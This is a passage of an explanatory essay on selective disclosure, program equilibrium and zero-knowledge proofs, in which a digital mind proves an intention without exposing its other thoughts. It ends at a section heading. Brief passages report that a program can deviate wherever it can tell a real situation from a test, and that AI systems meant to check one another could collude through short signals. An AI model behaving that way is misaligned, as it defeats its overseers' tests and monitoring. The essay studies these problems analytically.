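# Selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs about one's own intentions

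## The problem of proving an intention without exposing a mind

Selective disclosure means letting others verify a chosen fact about oneself while withholding the rest. A customer who proves to a barman that she is over eighteen without revealing her name or address has made a selective disclosure. Intentions are harder to prove because a person cannot hand one over for inspection, though a digital mind might be able to. A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, so that someone with enough access can store its state, copy it and examine it. Emulated human brains and sufficiently advanced AI systems would both count.

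Giving others enough access to verify a digital mind's promises would also expose everything else in it. A zero-knowledge proof, a tool from cryptography, might avoid this by convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Other designs rely on trusted inspectors or sealed records. All of them try to make a promise believable without requiring the mind to give up all its privacy.

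### Vera and her partner

Vera is a digital mind who works for one company and is about to start a joint project with another, which will show her its designs. She does not intend to copy them, and she would like the partner to know that. She also plans to leave her employer. This plan has nothing to do with the designs, and she has told nobody about it.

An *intention*, in the sense needed here, is a state of a mind that settles what that mind will do under stated conditions. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which someone can sincerely intend to diet and then eat the cake. If Vera's present state leaves open whether she will copy until the temptation arrives, she has no intention about copying in this sense. We assume throughout that such states are definite enough for someone to check.

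The *predicate* is the exact yes-or-no statement that Vera proves about her mind. It might be "if Vera gains access to the designs, she will make no copy of them for use outside the project". The wording matters because Vera could satisfy this predicate and still describe the designs to a competitor. Vera, who proves the statement, is the prover, and the partner, which checks the proof, is the verifier.

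A *commitment* is a pledge about future action that others have reason to believe. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, stresses that such belief makes people willing to rely on one another, and that institutions such as jobs, money and marriage depend on that willingness. Vera can make a pledge whenever she likes, but it is harder for her to give the partner a reason to believe it.

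### What both sides lose when neither can prove anything

Suppose the partner can either share its designs in full or withhold the important parts while still benefiting from Vera's work. Vera can either keep to the project or copy whatever she sees. The table gives the material gain from each combination, with Vera's first and the partner's second.

| | Partner shares in full | Partner holds back |
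|---|---|---|
| **Vera keeps to the project** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Vera copies** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner shares, Vera gets 3 by keeping to the project and 5 by copying. If the partner holds back, she gets 0 by keeping to the project and 1 by copying. Copying gives her more in either case, and by the same reasoning the partner does better by holding back. So Vera copies, the partner holds back, and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if Vera had kept to the project and the partner had shared.

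This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested in an experiment in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each better off confessing whatever the other does. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which from highest to lowest are the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for joint cooperation (3), the punishment for joint defection (1), and the lone cooperator's payoff (0). Neither player needs to guess the other's move or know the other's payoffs to see that defecting is better.

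Vera's case is not quite simultaneous, since the partner must open the designs before she can copy them, but this order does not solve the problem. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, and who both lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a day's help. The partner can likewise reason that Vera will be choosing between 3 and 5 once the designs are open, so it is better never to open them.

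All this assumes that material gain decides what Vera does. Suppose instead that some minds in her position firmly intend to keep to the project if the partner shares, and to stop work if it does not. If the partner shares, it gets 3 from one of these honest minds and 0 from a copier; if it holds back, it gets 1. If *p* is the probability that Vera is honest, sharing has an expected value of 3*p*, so the partner should share when *p* is above one third. If it thinks that only one such mind in five is honest, the expected value is 0.6 and it will refuse. An honest Vera then loses 2 because other minds in her position would have copied.

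### Why saying so does not help

Vera could simply say that she will not copy. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they do not directly affect anyone's payoff, though economists do not consider them always worthless. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a firm that must place a worker, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and hate it if she were less able, the firm can just ask her, because she gains nothing by lying. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

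Farrell and Rabin call the missing property self-signaling. A claim is self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if, and only if, it is true. "I will not copy your designs" is not self-signaling. An honest Vera gains 2 if the partner believes her (3 instead of 1), while a copier gains 4 (5 instead of 1), so the copier has a stronger motive to say it. Since both would say it, the promise leaves the partner's estimate at one in five.

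Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk gained more from trade than the theoretical maximum, and they suspect that some people tell the truth despite their incentives. A partner can rely on that a little when dealing with humans. It is much less clear that it can do so with a digital mind, whose honesty depends on how somebody built or selected it.

The partner needs evidence that a copier would find hard to produce. An examination might pass every honest mind and one copier in twenty. Of a hundred minds like Vera, the twenty honest ones would pass, and so would four of the eighty copiers. A mind that has passed is then honest with probability 20/24, or about 83 per cent, so sharing with it is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for holding back. With these payoffs a much cruder examination would do, because the partner should share with a mind that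 passes if fewer than half of the copiers pass. But the examination must be much stricter if betrayal does more harm. If betrayal left the partner with −20 instead of 0, the partner would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that Vera was honest, and the examination could pass no more than about one copier in 42.

### Minds that others can read

Game theory usually treats players as opaque, meaning that each sees the other's moves but not the thinking behind them. The philosopher David Gauthier called players "transparent" if others can see their intentions completely. Human beings fall somewhere in between. Capraro and Halpern (2016) explain why people in experiments cooperate more than is in their material interest by modeling them as "translucent" players, who believe that the other side may notice if they switch to defection, perhaps by sensing their guilt.

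The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a transparent player to carry out an intention if the player would gain by ignoring it. This is a serious worry for humans, but less so for software. Peter Danielson, whose work the entry discusses, treats a player as a program that runs as written, so the disposition others read is the same rule that later produces the choice. This is why the strict sense of intention is needed. The content of the intention also matters, because others can exploit a player they can see will cooperate whatever they do. Vera does better to show that she will keep to the project if her partner shares. The theory of program equilibrium studies this kind of conditional plan in programs that read one another before they move.

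In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes the economics and sociology of a world of "ems", emulations of particular human brains. He suggests that two ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states. But most of his ems fear the theft of their minds, because a thief with a copy could enslave it, torture it or extract its secrets. This is the extreme form of Vera's problem. If she gives the partner a full copy of herself so that it can look for plans to steal designs, it will also have her plan to leave her employer, and will still have it after the project ends.

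In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims put forward "very tentatively", Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect that people will eventually be able to engineer and inspect the motivations of AI systems, and that digital minds will be able to adopt promises in a stable way. One application they discuss is the "treaty bot", an AI that two rivals build to enforce an agreement between them, and that both can trust because both can inspect it. This method fails if one side lacks the skill to detect a hidden flaw that the other has planted. They also note that verifying an AI's trustworthiness would be far from trivial even if the AI is in fact trustworthy, especially if it can think strategically. So Vera could give up her privacy entirely and still fail to convince a partner that did not know how to interpret what it saw.

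Making promises so easy to believe could also harm some people. Bostrom and Shulman list criminal conspiracies and despots among those who would gain from better coordination. A gang is harder to break up if its members can prove their loyalty to one another.

### Blushing, and a cryptographic substitute

Human beings may already have a partial solution. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) began with the blush, which can embarrass people by giving away a lie. But where a situation calls for trust, "there can be great advantage in being known to be a blusher". Frank's model explains how people could benefit from tastes that commit them to actions they will later find unattractive. *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), a review of the book in which Frank developed the idea, gives the two main cases: guilt keeps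 people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Ross and Dumouchel, in *Emotions as strategic signals*, argue that Frank's theory is a version of Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the policy of cooperating with those who would cooperate in return, and that this policy fails as game theory. Others think the theory has had too little attention, and *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes its role in the scientific debate as "surprisingly modest". The dispute is largely about whether evolution could have produced such dispositions and whether rational agents could keep to them. A designer of digital minds can partly avoid these questions by building the disposition in, but still has to find a way to show it to others.

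The blush is an attractive model for that second problem because an onlooker can see that something is amiss while the rest of the mind stays private. Its weakness is that people can't choose when they blush or what the blush reveals. A blush is also evidence only as long as people can't produce or suppress it at will, and a digital mind could presumably do both with a virtual blush.

In the abstract of his talk *Making machines rage, love, and cry with cryptography*, Jason Morton starts from the theory that tears are a credible request for help and anger is a credible threat to fight even at irrational risk. Morton says AI systems have a harder time making credible commitments about their mental state and future behaviour, and that zero-knowledge proofs could enable them to do so. The speaker profile *Jason Morton* lists him as a former professor of mathematics at Penn State and the founder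 of EZKL, a company that makes verifiable AI systems.

This claim goes well beyond the one Morton made when Fortune (2023) interviewed him about combining such proofs with machine learning. He spoke of proving to people that "the model that they think is running is the one that's running". Such a proof would assure the partner that it was dealing with Vera and not another program. It would not show whether Vera means to copy the designs. Proving that would also require finding the property of her program that amounts to the intention.

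### Three routes

Vera could use her stored state to compute a cryptographic proof that the predicate is true of her. The partner could then check the proof without seeing that state.

She could submit to a sealed inspection, in which an examiner sees her whole mind inside a closed environment and only the agreed answer leaves it. In Hanson's book, for example, ems put copies of themselves into a "safe" that returns a single bit. Bostrom and Shulman's paper describes a digital inspector that reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the search.

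Or she could escrow a copy of her state from the day she made the promise. A third party would keep it sealed and open it only if the partner later accused her of copying. Hanson expects archived copies to help em courts establish what a defendant knew and intended. If no dispute arises, nobody reads the record, and her plan to leave her employer stays private. But the partner must reveal its designs before anyone has examined the record.

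## How little a mind must reveal for a commitment to hold

Each of Vera's three routes would give her partner a single fact about her. Game theory can help show whether a single fact is enough, before anyone works out how to prove it. The research began with players that reveal everything.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses, because a program is both a set of instructions and a file. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a very short program that cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise.

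If Vera and her partner both submit it, the texts match, both cooperate, and each gets 3. If Vera submits anything else, the texts differ and her partner's program defects, which leaves her with at most 1. Neither side can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. They cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

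*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalized the idea from programs to "commitment devices", which include contracts, advertisements and hired agents. In one of its examples, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma and each can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards any other kind. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, and the lawyers need to know only each other's type.

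Conditional promises can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. They avoid the problem by making each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it selects. They prove that, with this restriction, two players can reach in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other does.

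Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe Tennenholtz's original equilibria as "very brittle" because two programs that behave identically but differ by one character will defect against each other. One remedy is to run the other program and copy what it does, while cooperating unconditionally with a small probability so that two such programs do not simulate each other forever. Another is to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyze DupocBot, a program that defects unless it can find such a proof within a fixed length. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate.

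All these programs still need the other side's source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that, in practice, agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their code or strategies. Vera's source code is her mind, so revealing it would mean giving up all the privacy she wants to keep.

### Deviations that nobody can see

Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that have less information about each other. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's text. The belief lists the programs that the opponent might have submitted, with a probability for each. A "transparency map" fixes the belief that each program gives its opponent. Maps range from revealing nothing, when every program gives the same belief, to revealing everything, when each program's belief assigns probability 1 to that program.

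A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can replace the program it planned to submit with one that takes any action the player chooses and looks the same to the other side. This must be possible whatever program it planned to submit and whatever it learns about the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses its program at random, the equilibrium outcomes with disclosure are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only one is joint defection.

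To prove this, suppose that two programs cooperate in equilibrium, and Vera replaces hers with one that gives the partner the same belief but copies the designs. The partner's program still shares, so Vera gets 5 instead of 3, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument excludes every outcome in which a player would gain by changing only its own action. Conversely, if neither player would gain by changing its action, two programs that always take those actions are in equilibrium under any transparency map.

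The amount Vera discloses therefore does not matter in itself. Even if she published her memories, her tastes and her plan to leave her employer, the partner would have no reason to share if a copier could publish the same things. Testing has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent has seen a player's behavior only on certain test inputs, the player can deviate on every other input without being detected. The tests deter the player only if it cannot tell the real situation from a test.

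### A commitment that needs one bit

The theorem shows when disclosure is useless, but not how little disclosure is enough. We built the following example within the model of Duclaux and colleagues. Each program shows the other a single bit, which is 1 if the program cooperates when it sees a 1, and 0 if it does not. Since a program sees nothing but the other's bit, there are only four possible programs. Seeing either bit narrows the other program down to two possibilities, which we can treat as equally likely.

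Suppose the partner submits "cooperate if the other's bit is 1, otherwise defect". The partner's own bit is then 1. The table shows the outcome for each program Vera could submit, with the payoffs from the original game.

| Vera's program | Vera's bit | Partner's move | Vera's move | Vera's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if the other's bit is 1, otherwise defect | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
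| Always cooperate | 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defect | 0 | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Defect if the other's bit is 1, otherwise cooperate | 0 | Defect | Defect | 1 |

No program gives Vera more than 3, so she has no reason to switch from the first one. The game is symmetric, so the same is true of her partner. To exploit her partner, Vera would need a program that defects on seeing a 1, but any such program has a bit of 0, so her partner would defect too. The example also avoids the problem with the two shops, because the bit describes what a program would do on seeing a 1, regardless of what it actually does.

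The conditional program is also safe. It cooperates only with a program whose bit is 1, and that program receives a 1 in return and cooperates, so the conditional program never gets the lone cooperator's payoff of 0. But the bit does not guarantee cooperation, because if both sides submit "always defect", neither gains by switching and each still gets 1.

Whether one bit is enough depends on what it reports. If the bit reported whether a program cooperates when it sees a 0, no pair of programs could sustain joint cooperation in a pure equilibrium, because at least one side could switch to "always defect" and the other would still cooperate.

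In Vera's actual situation, one bit from her would be enough. She needs none from her partner because it moves first. She only has to prove that she will keep to the project if the partner shares and stop work if it does not.

Duclaux and colleagues tested experimentally how much transparency cooperation needs. They had eight simple programs play a prisoner's dilemma and measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. They also varied the minimum probability of facing a suitable opponent that a program required before it cooperated. When this minimum was 50 per cent, cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14 if the signal reflected behavior, and 0.07 if it reflected the structure of the source code. When it was 80 per cent and the signal reflected behavior, every equilibrium gave joint defection at a transparency of 0.47, but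 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. When it was 100 per cent, cooperation needed full transparency.

These thresholds apply to signals about an opponent's general identity, but a signal about the right question can be much shorter. Telling apart about a million equally likely programs takes twenty bits, so one bit removes at most a twentieth of the uncertainty. Yet the argument from the table works just as well with a million programs, since any program that defects on seeing a 1 still shows a 0. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about such short signals, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use them to collude.

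Another kind of limited signal measures how alike the players are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and others, programs receive a single measure of their similarity to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) treats similarity as the probability *b* that the other player will make the same change of strategy. With Vera's payoffs, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting would get 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4*b*. Switching brings no gain once *b* reaches one half. This could protect Vera's privacy well, but only if her partner resembles her and both accept that her own choice is evidence about the partner's. A company that employs human managers might reasonably accept neither condition.

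### When proof of strength exposes a weakness

In the one-bit example, Vera's bit can be separated from everything else about her, but a real mind may be harder to separate into parts. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, examine this problem using the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a division. If country 2 rejects it, they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, and both bear the costs of war. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and only country 2 knows which.

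In this example, whose numbers are our own, country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and war takes 0.1 from each side. A strong country 2 therefore expects 0.6 from fighting and rejects any smaller share, while a weak one expects 0.2 and accepts that much. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type accepts, and keep 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, it keeps 0.8 when country 2 is weak, but a strong country 2 fights, and country 1 then expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If *q* is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.6*q* to country 1, which is more than 0.4 whenever *q* is below two thirds. Country 1 then makes the low offer, and if country 2 is strong, they fight and expect a total of 0.8 out of a possible 1, because the war wastes 0.2.

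Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also see its weak point, which could be in either of two places. Suppose that if country 1 attacks the right place, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3, and that if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. Country 1 will not attack at random, because it would lose 0.05 on average, but it will attack once it knows where to strike. The table shows the result of each kind of disclosure when country 2 is strong and *q* is below two thirds.

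| What country 2 discloses | Result | Country 1 | Country 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Strength and weak point, unconditionally | Settlement, then an attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Strength alone | Settlement | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Strength and weak point, if country 1 first commits to fair terms | Settlement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Unconditional full disclosure would halve country 2's payoff, so it refuses the inspectors and fights. Disclosing only its strength prevents the war and keeps its weak point secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that a strong country would prefer this to silence, though with these payoffs it gets 0.6 either way, because country 1 makes the offer and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Once strong countries disclose, any country that stays silent can be identified as weak, which starts the process economists call unraveling.

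The last row shows *conditional disclosure*. Country 2 admits the inspectors if and only if country 1 has committed to giving a strong country 0.7 and to leaving the weak point alone. Each side then gets 0.1 more than it would from war. The inspection is still necessary, because a weak country would claim to be strong to get 0.7.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's proposed settlement gives each country a share equal to its chance of winning, so a weak country 2 gets 0.3. Averaged over both types, country 1 gets 0.7 − 0.4*q*. If *q* is below one half, that is less than it would get without any disclosure. Country 1 still accepts in equilibrium, because country 2 has committed to fighting if country 1 refuses. So conditional disclosure can prevent a war partly by making the threat of war believable.

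### What conditional disclosure can achieve

Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results that show how wide a range of outcomes players can sustain in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove one for players with private information who can make both their actions and their disclosures depend on each other's commitments. An outcome is possible in equilibrium if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

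- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan of action produces it.
- It is "interim individually rational". Each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others cooperated to punish it and told it nothing.

In the proof, every player has a similar device. If all the devices match, the players reveal their private information to one another and carry out the plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share their information only with one another and punish that player. Some of the possible outcomes are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. But the theorem does not predict which outcome the players will choose, and they may disagree about which is fair.

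The theorem offers limited privacy, because the players in its proof reveal all their private information to each other when everything goes well. If Vera used conditional disclosure, her partner might commit not to tell her employer that she plans to leave, but the partner would still know. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could avoid this by putting copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what the agents' devices allow, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

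If Vera can prove the relevant fact without revealing anything else, she may not need to attach conditions to her disclosure. But DiGiovanni and Clifton give two examples in which unconditional disclosure is not enough, even though players can disclose any part of their information.

In the first example, two firms bid for a good, and both pay their bids even if they lose. Each firm's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and each bids half the square of that valuation. A firm that values the good at 0.8 bids 0.32 and wins with probability 0.8, so it expects a profit of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32. The firms could do much better if the one with the higher valuation won with a tiny bid and the other bid nothing. The firm that values the good at 0.8 would then expect almost 0.64. This plan requires each firm to know the other's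 true valuation, because the firm due to lose would gain by overstating its own. Unconditional disclosure does not provide that knowledge, because both firms prefer to stay silent.

The second example is a village at the foot of a mountain. Its warriors are camped above it, and the higher their camp, the stronger they are. If negotiations fail, the enemy will send paratroopers and try to land them close to the camp, while the village wants them to land as high as possible. A village with a low camp gains by staying silent, because the enemy then aims for the average position of all the silent camps, which is higher than its own. Unraveling therefore stops partway. With war costs of 0.1 on each side, villages whose strength is above about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 disclose it. The rest, about 62 per cent of possible villages, stay silent, are offered nothing and fight. In at least some of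 these wars, conditional disclosure could have secured a settlement that left both sides better off.

### Players who might give themselves away

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, show that an accidental disclosure can have some of the same effect as a deliberate one. Two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued brings a large penalty *p*. Each firm discusses the decision with its board and believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability *ε*, and that the other firm would respond by suing too. If *pε* is greater than *r*, neither sues. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, a leak probability just above 5 per cent is enough to deter both firms. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

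If Vera's partner would notice a plan to copy with probability *ε*, and would then hold back, Vera expects 5 − 4*ε* from planning to copy. She therefore keeps to the project only if *ε* is above one half. The partner's chance of noticing must be higher here because the gain from copying is large compared with the loss from discovery.

Program equilibrium requires the players' programs to be common knowledge, whereas Halpern and Pass require only that players have beliefs about what would happen if someone changed plans. Their main theorem therefore predicts less. It rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff from some other strategy, and the test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. Cooperation survives in Vera's game because its best payoff is 3 and the worst payoff from defecting is 1. But defection survives too, so rational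 players may cooperate, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

### What the models assume about truth

Nearly all these results depend on signals that players cannot fake. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs the same text that the other program reads. In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, a player's actual program determines what the other side learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton let a player be vague, but the range of possibilities it discloses must include the truth. Halpern and Pass require only that players believe plans may leak, though it's hard to see how that belief would last if plans never leaked.

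Cooperation in the one-bit example can survive some faking. Suppose a program that defects on seeing a 1 can still show a 1 with probability *f*. Vera then expects 5*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*f*, from submitting it, so cooperation holds as long as *f* is no more than one half. If copying the designs were worth 20 to her instead of 5, the limit would fall to 2/19, or about 10.5 per cent. This limit concerns the incentives of Vera or whoever builds her. Even if the partner is confident that most minds like her are honest, a signal that is too easy to fake gives the next builder a reason to make a mind that copies the designs.

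A true signal can also hurt the person who receives it. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, consider a cautious player, A, who always picks the move with the best guaranteed payoff. Moving left would give A either 0 or 2, and moving right would give A either 1 or 3, depending on how the other player, B, responds. A moves right, and B then chooses the option that gives A 3 and B 2. But suppose B truthfully reveals beforehand that B will give A 2 if A moves left. Left now guarantees A 2, while right guarantees only 1, so A moves left. A ends up with 2 instead of 3, and B gets 3 instead of 2.

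The effect grows with the length of the game. If A and B take turns, make *n* decisions each and always have two options, B needs at most *n* disclosures to bring about any outcome that such disclosures could produce. With ten decisions each, the game has more than a million possible endings, and B needs at most ten true statements about its own future moves. The result depends on A being extremely cautious, and a player who could predict B's choices would be harder to steer. Vera's partner still has a reason to choose the predicate instead of accepting whichever true facts she offers.

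The partner must also know that the predicate is about the right program. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a player has to show that the code it shared governs its behavior. If Vera proves her bit about one program and then lets another do the work, the partner will lose its designs even if the proof is sound.

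## What a zero-knowledge proof shows and what it hides

One bit from Vera was enough for her partner only because, in the model, she could not fake it. Cryptography can make such a bit very hard to fake if it answers a question a computer can check.

People usually prove something by showing the evidence. Someone who claims that a road network has a tour visiting every town exactly once can show the tour, but the other side then learns the tour itself as well as the fact that one exists. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, studied how much of this extra knowledge a proof has to reveal, and found that for some statements it need not reveal any.

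### Three conditions and a simulator

Their proofs are conversations in which the prover and the verifier can both make random choices. *Completeness* means that the verifier will almost certainly accept a true statement if both sides follow the rules, so an honest Vera is unlikely to be rejected. *Soundness* means that the verifier will almost certainly reject a false statement, whatever the prover does, so her partner is unlikely to be fooled by a lie.

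*Zero knowledge* protects Vera's privacy. It requires that the verifier can feasibly compute nothing more after the conversation than it could have computed knowing only that the statement is true. To show this, Goldwasser and colleagues require a *simulator*, a program that never talks to the prover but produces transcripts that look like real ones. If a simulator exists, the verifier could have run it and obtained the same kind of transcript on its own, so it learned nothing from the real transcript except that the statement is true.

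The simulated transcripts may have exactly the same probability distribution as the real ones, or one that differs only negligibly. In the weakest version, the distributions may differ more, but no feasible computation can distinguish them.

The condition must also hold for verifiers that cheat. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a proof that a number *y* is not a square modulo *x*, meaning that no square leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. The verifier secretly prepares some random squares, multiplies some of them by *y*, and asks the prover which ones it multiplied. The prover can tell if *y* is not a square, but can only guess if it is. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because it already knew them. But a dishonest verifier could send some other number and find out whether that number is a square, which it may have been unable to compute itself.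 Vera's partner could likewise use a badly designed proof to ask her questions she never agreed to answer.

### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Schnorr's protocol, published in 1991, is simple enough to work through by hand. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) uses it as a building block for the hidden rules described below.

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. Repeated multiplication by 2 gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then starts again, so the cycle has eleven steps. Vera's secret is 7, and her public value is the seventh number in the cycle, 13. She wants to prove that she knows which power of 2 gives 13 without revealing it. With numbers this small, anyone can find the power by counting along the list. When the length of the cycle is a number with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible way to find the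 power on an ordinary computer. Mathematicians call this task the discrete logarithm problem.

1. Vera picks a random number for this proof only, called a nonce. She picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The partner picks a random challenge, 3.
3. Vera multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds the nonce, which gives 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so she sends the remainder of 25 on division by 11, which is 3.
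4. The partner checks that 2 raised to the response equals the first message times 13 raised to the challenge. On one side, 2³ = 8. On the other, 13³ leaves 12, and 16 × 12 = 192 leaves 8. The two sides match.

The response does not reveal the secret because the partner does not know which of eleven possible numbers the nonce was.

To see why the protocol is sound, suppose that after sending 16 Vera could also answer the challenge 5. Her response would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which leaves 6 on division by 11. Raising the challenge by 2 raises the response by 3, so twice the secret must also leave 3, and the secret must be 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges after the same first message can therefore calculate the secret. Someone who cannot calculate it can prepare for at most one challenge and passes one time in eleven, a chance that becomes negligible in a full-sized version.

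The same calculation is a danger to digital minds in particular because, unlike human provers, they can be rewound. If someone restores Vera from a mental snapshot taken just after she chose her nonce, and then gives her a different challenge, they will have two responses and can work out her secret.

### How to fake a transcript

The simulator for Schnorr's protocol works backwards. It first picks a challenge, say 2, and a response, say 5, and then calculates the first message that makes the check succeed. Dividing 2⁵ by 23 leaves 9, and dividing 13² by 23 leaves 8, so the first message must be a number that, when multiplied by 8 and divided by 23, leaves 9. That number is 4, because 4 × 8 = 32, which leaves 9.

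| | Real transcript | Fake transcript |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 16 | 4 |
| Challenge | 3 | 2 |
| Response | 3 | 5 |
| 2 raised to the response | 8 | 9 |
| First message × 13 raised to the challenge | 8 | 9 |
| Order in which the numbers were chosen | Message, challenge, response | Challenge, response, message |

The fake required no knowledge of the secret. Nothing in it looks wrong either, since Vera would have produced the same three numbers if her nonce and the partner's challenge had both been 2.

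Even though anyone can fake a transcript of the proof, the proof convinces the partner because the partner chose the challenge itself after receiving the first message. A transcript does not show that order, which is why some of these proofs are deniable.

Working backwards succeeds only if the partner picks its challenge at random. A dishonest partner might choose the challenge after studying the first message, so Canetti and colleagues describe Schnorr's protocol as "honest-verifier zero knowledge". With eleven possible challenges, a simulator can still guess the challenge, prepare a first message to match, and start again whenever the partner's program picks a different one. This takes eleven attempts on average, but with astronomically many challenges it would in practice never finish.

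Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof that a number *is* a square by making each challenge a single bit and repeating the exchange. The simulator then guesses right half the time in each round. A lying prover does too, but it has to guess right in every round, and its chance of doing so over twenty rounds is about one in a million. When betrayal was very harmful, Vera's partner needed an examination that passed no more than one copier in 42. Six rounds would meet that standard, since a liar passes all six one time in 64. But that figure covers only copiers who lie about satisfying the predicate, not those who truthfully satisfy a badly worded one.

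### Fixing the data before proving anything about it

Schnorr's protocol proves that Vera knows a number. To prove something about her mind, she first has to fix which state of it she is describing. Otherwise she could describe a different state each time the partner asked a question.

A *cryptographic commitment* is a string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that the data cannot be swapped later. Canetti and colleagues give a simple scheme for a single bit. To illustrate it with the same small numbers, suppose a public lottery has picked 2 and 13, and nobody, including Vera, knows which power of 2 gives 13. Vera publishes a random power of 2 to fix the bit 0, or a random power of 13 to fix the bit 1. She can later open the commitment by revealing the bit and the exponent she used.

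If she publishes 16, the partner cannot tell which bit she committed to, because 16 is both 2⁴ and 13¹⁰. To change the bit later, she would need to know both exponents, and anyone who knows that 2⁴ = 13¹⁰ can work out that 13 = 2⁷. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as solving the discrete logarithm problem.

The guarantee that the bit stays hidden is stronger than the guarantee that Vera can't change it. No amount of computing power can reveal the bit, since both values fit the published number equally well. But Vera can't change it only because doing so requires solving a hard problem, which Canetti and colleagues note quantum computers could probably solve. A future quantum computer might let her forge an opening, but it would not expose bits she had hidden years before. This suits a mind whose secrets may matter for centuries, whereas many other schemes protect the secret only against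 feasible computation.

Publishing a large number for every bit of a whole mind would be impractical. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, so Vera could commit to her whole state at once by adding random data to the file and publishing its hash. The secrecy of her state would then depend on the quality of the hash function.

### Which statements have such proofs

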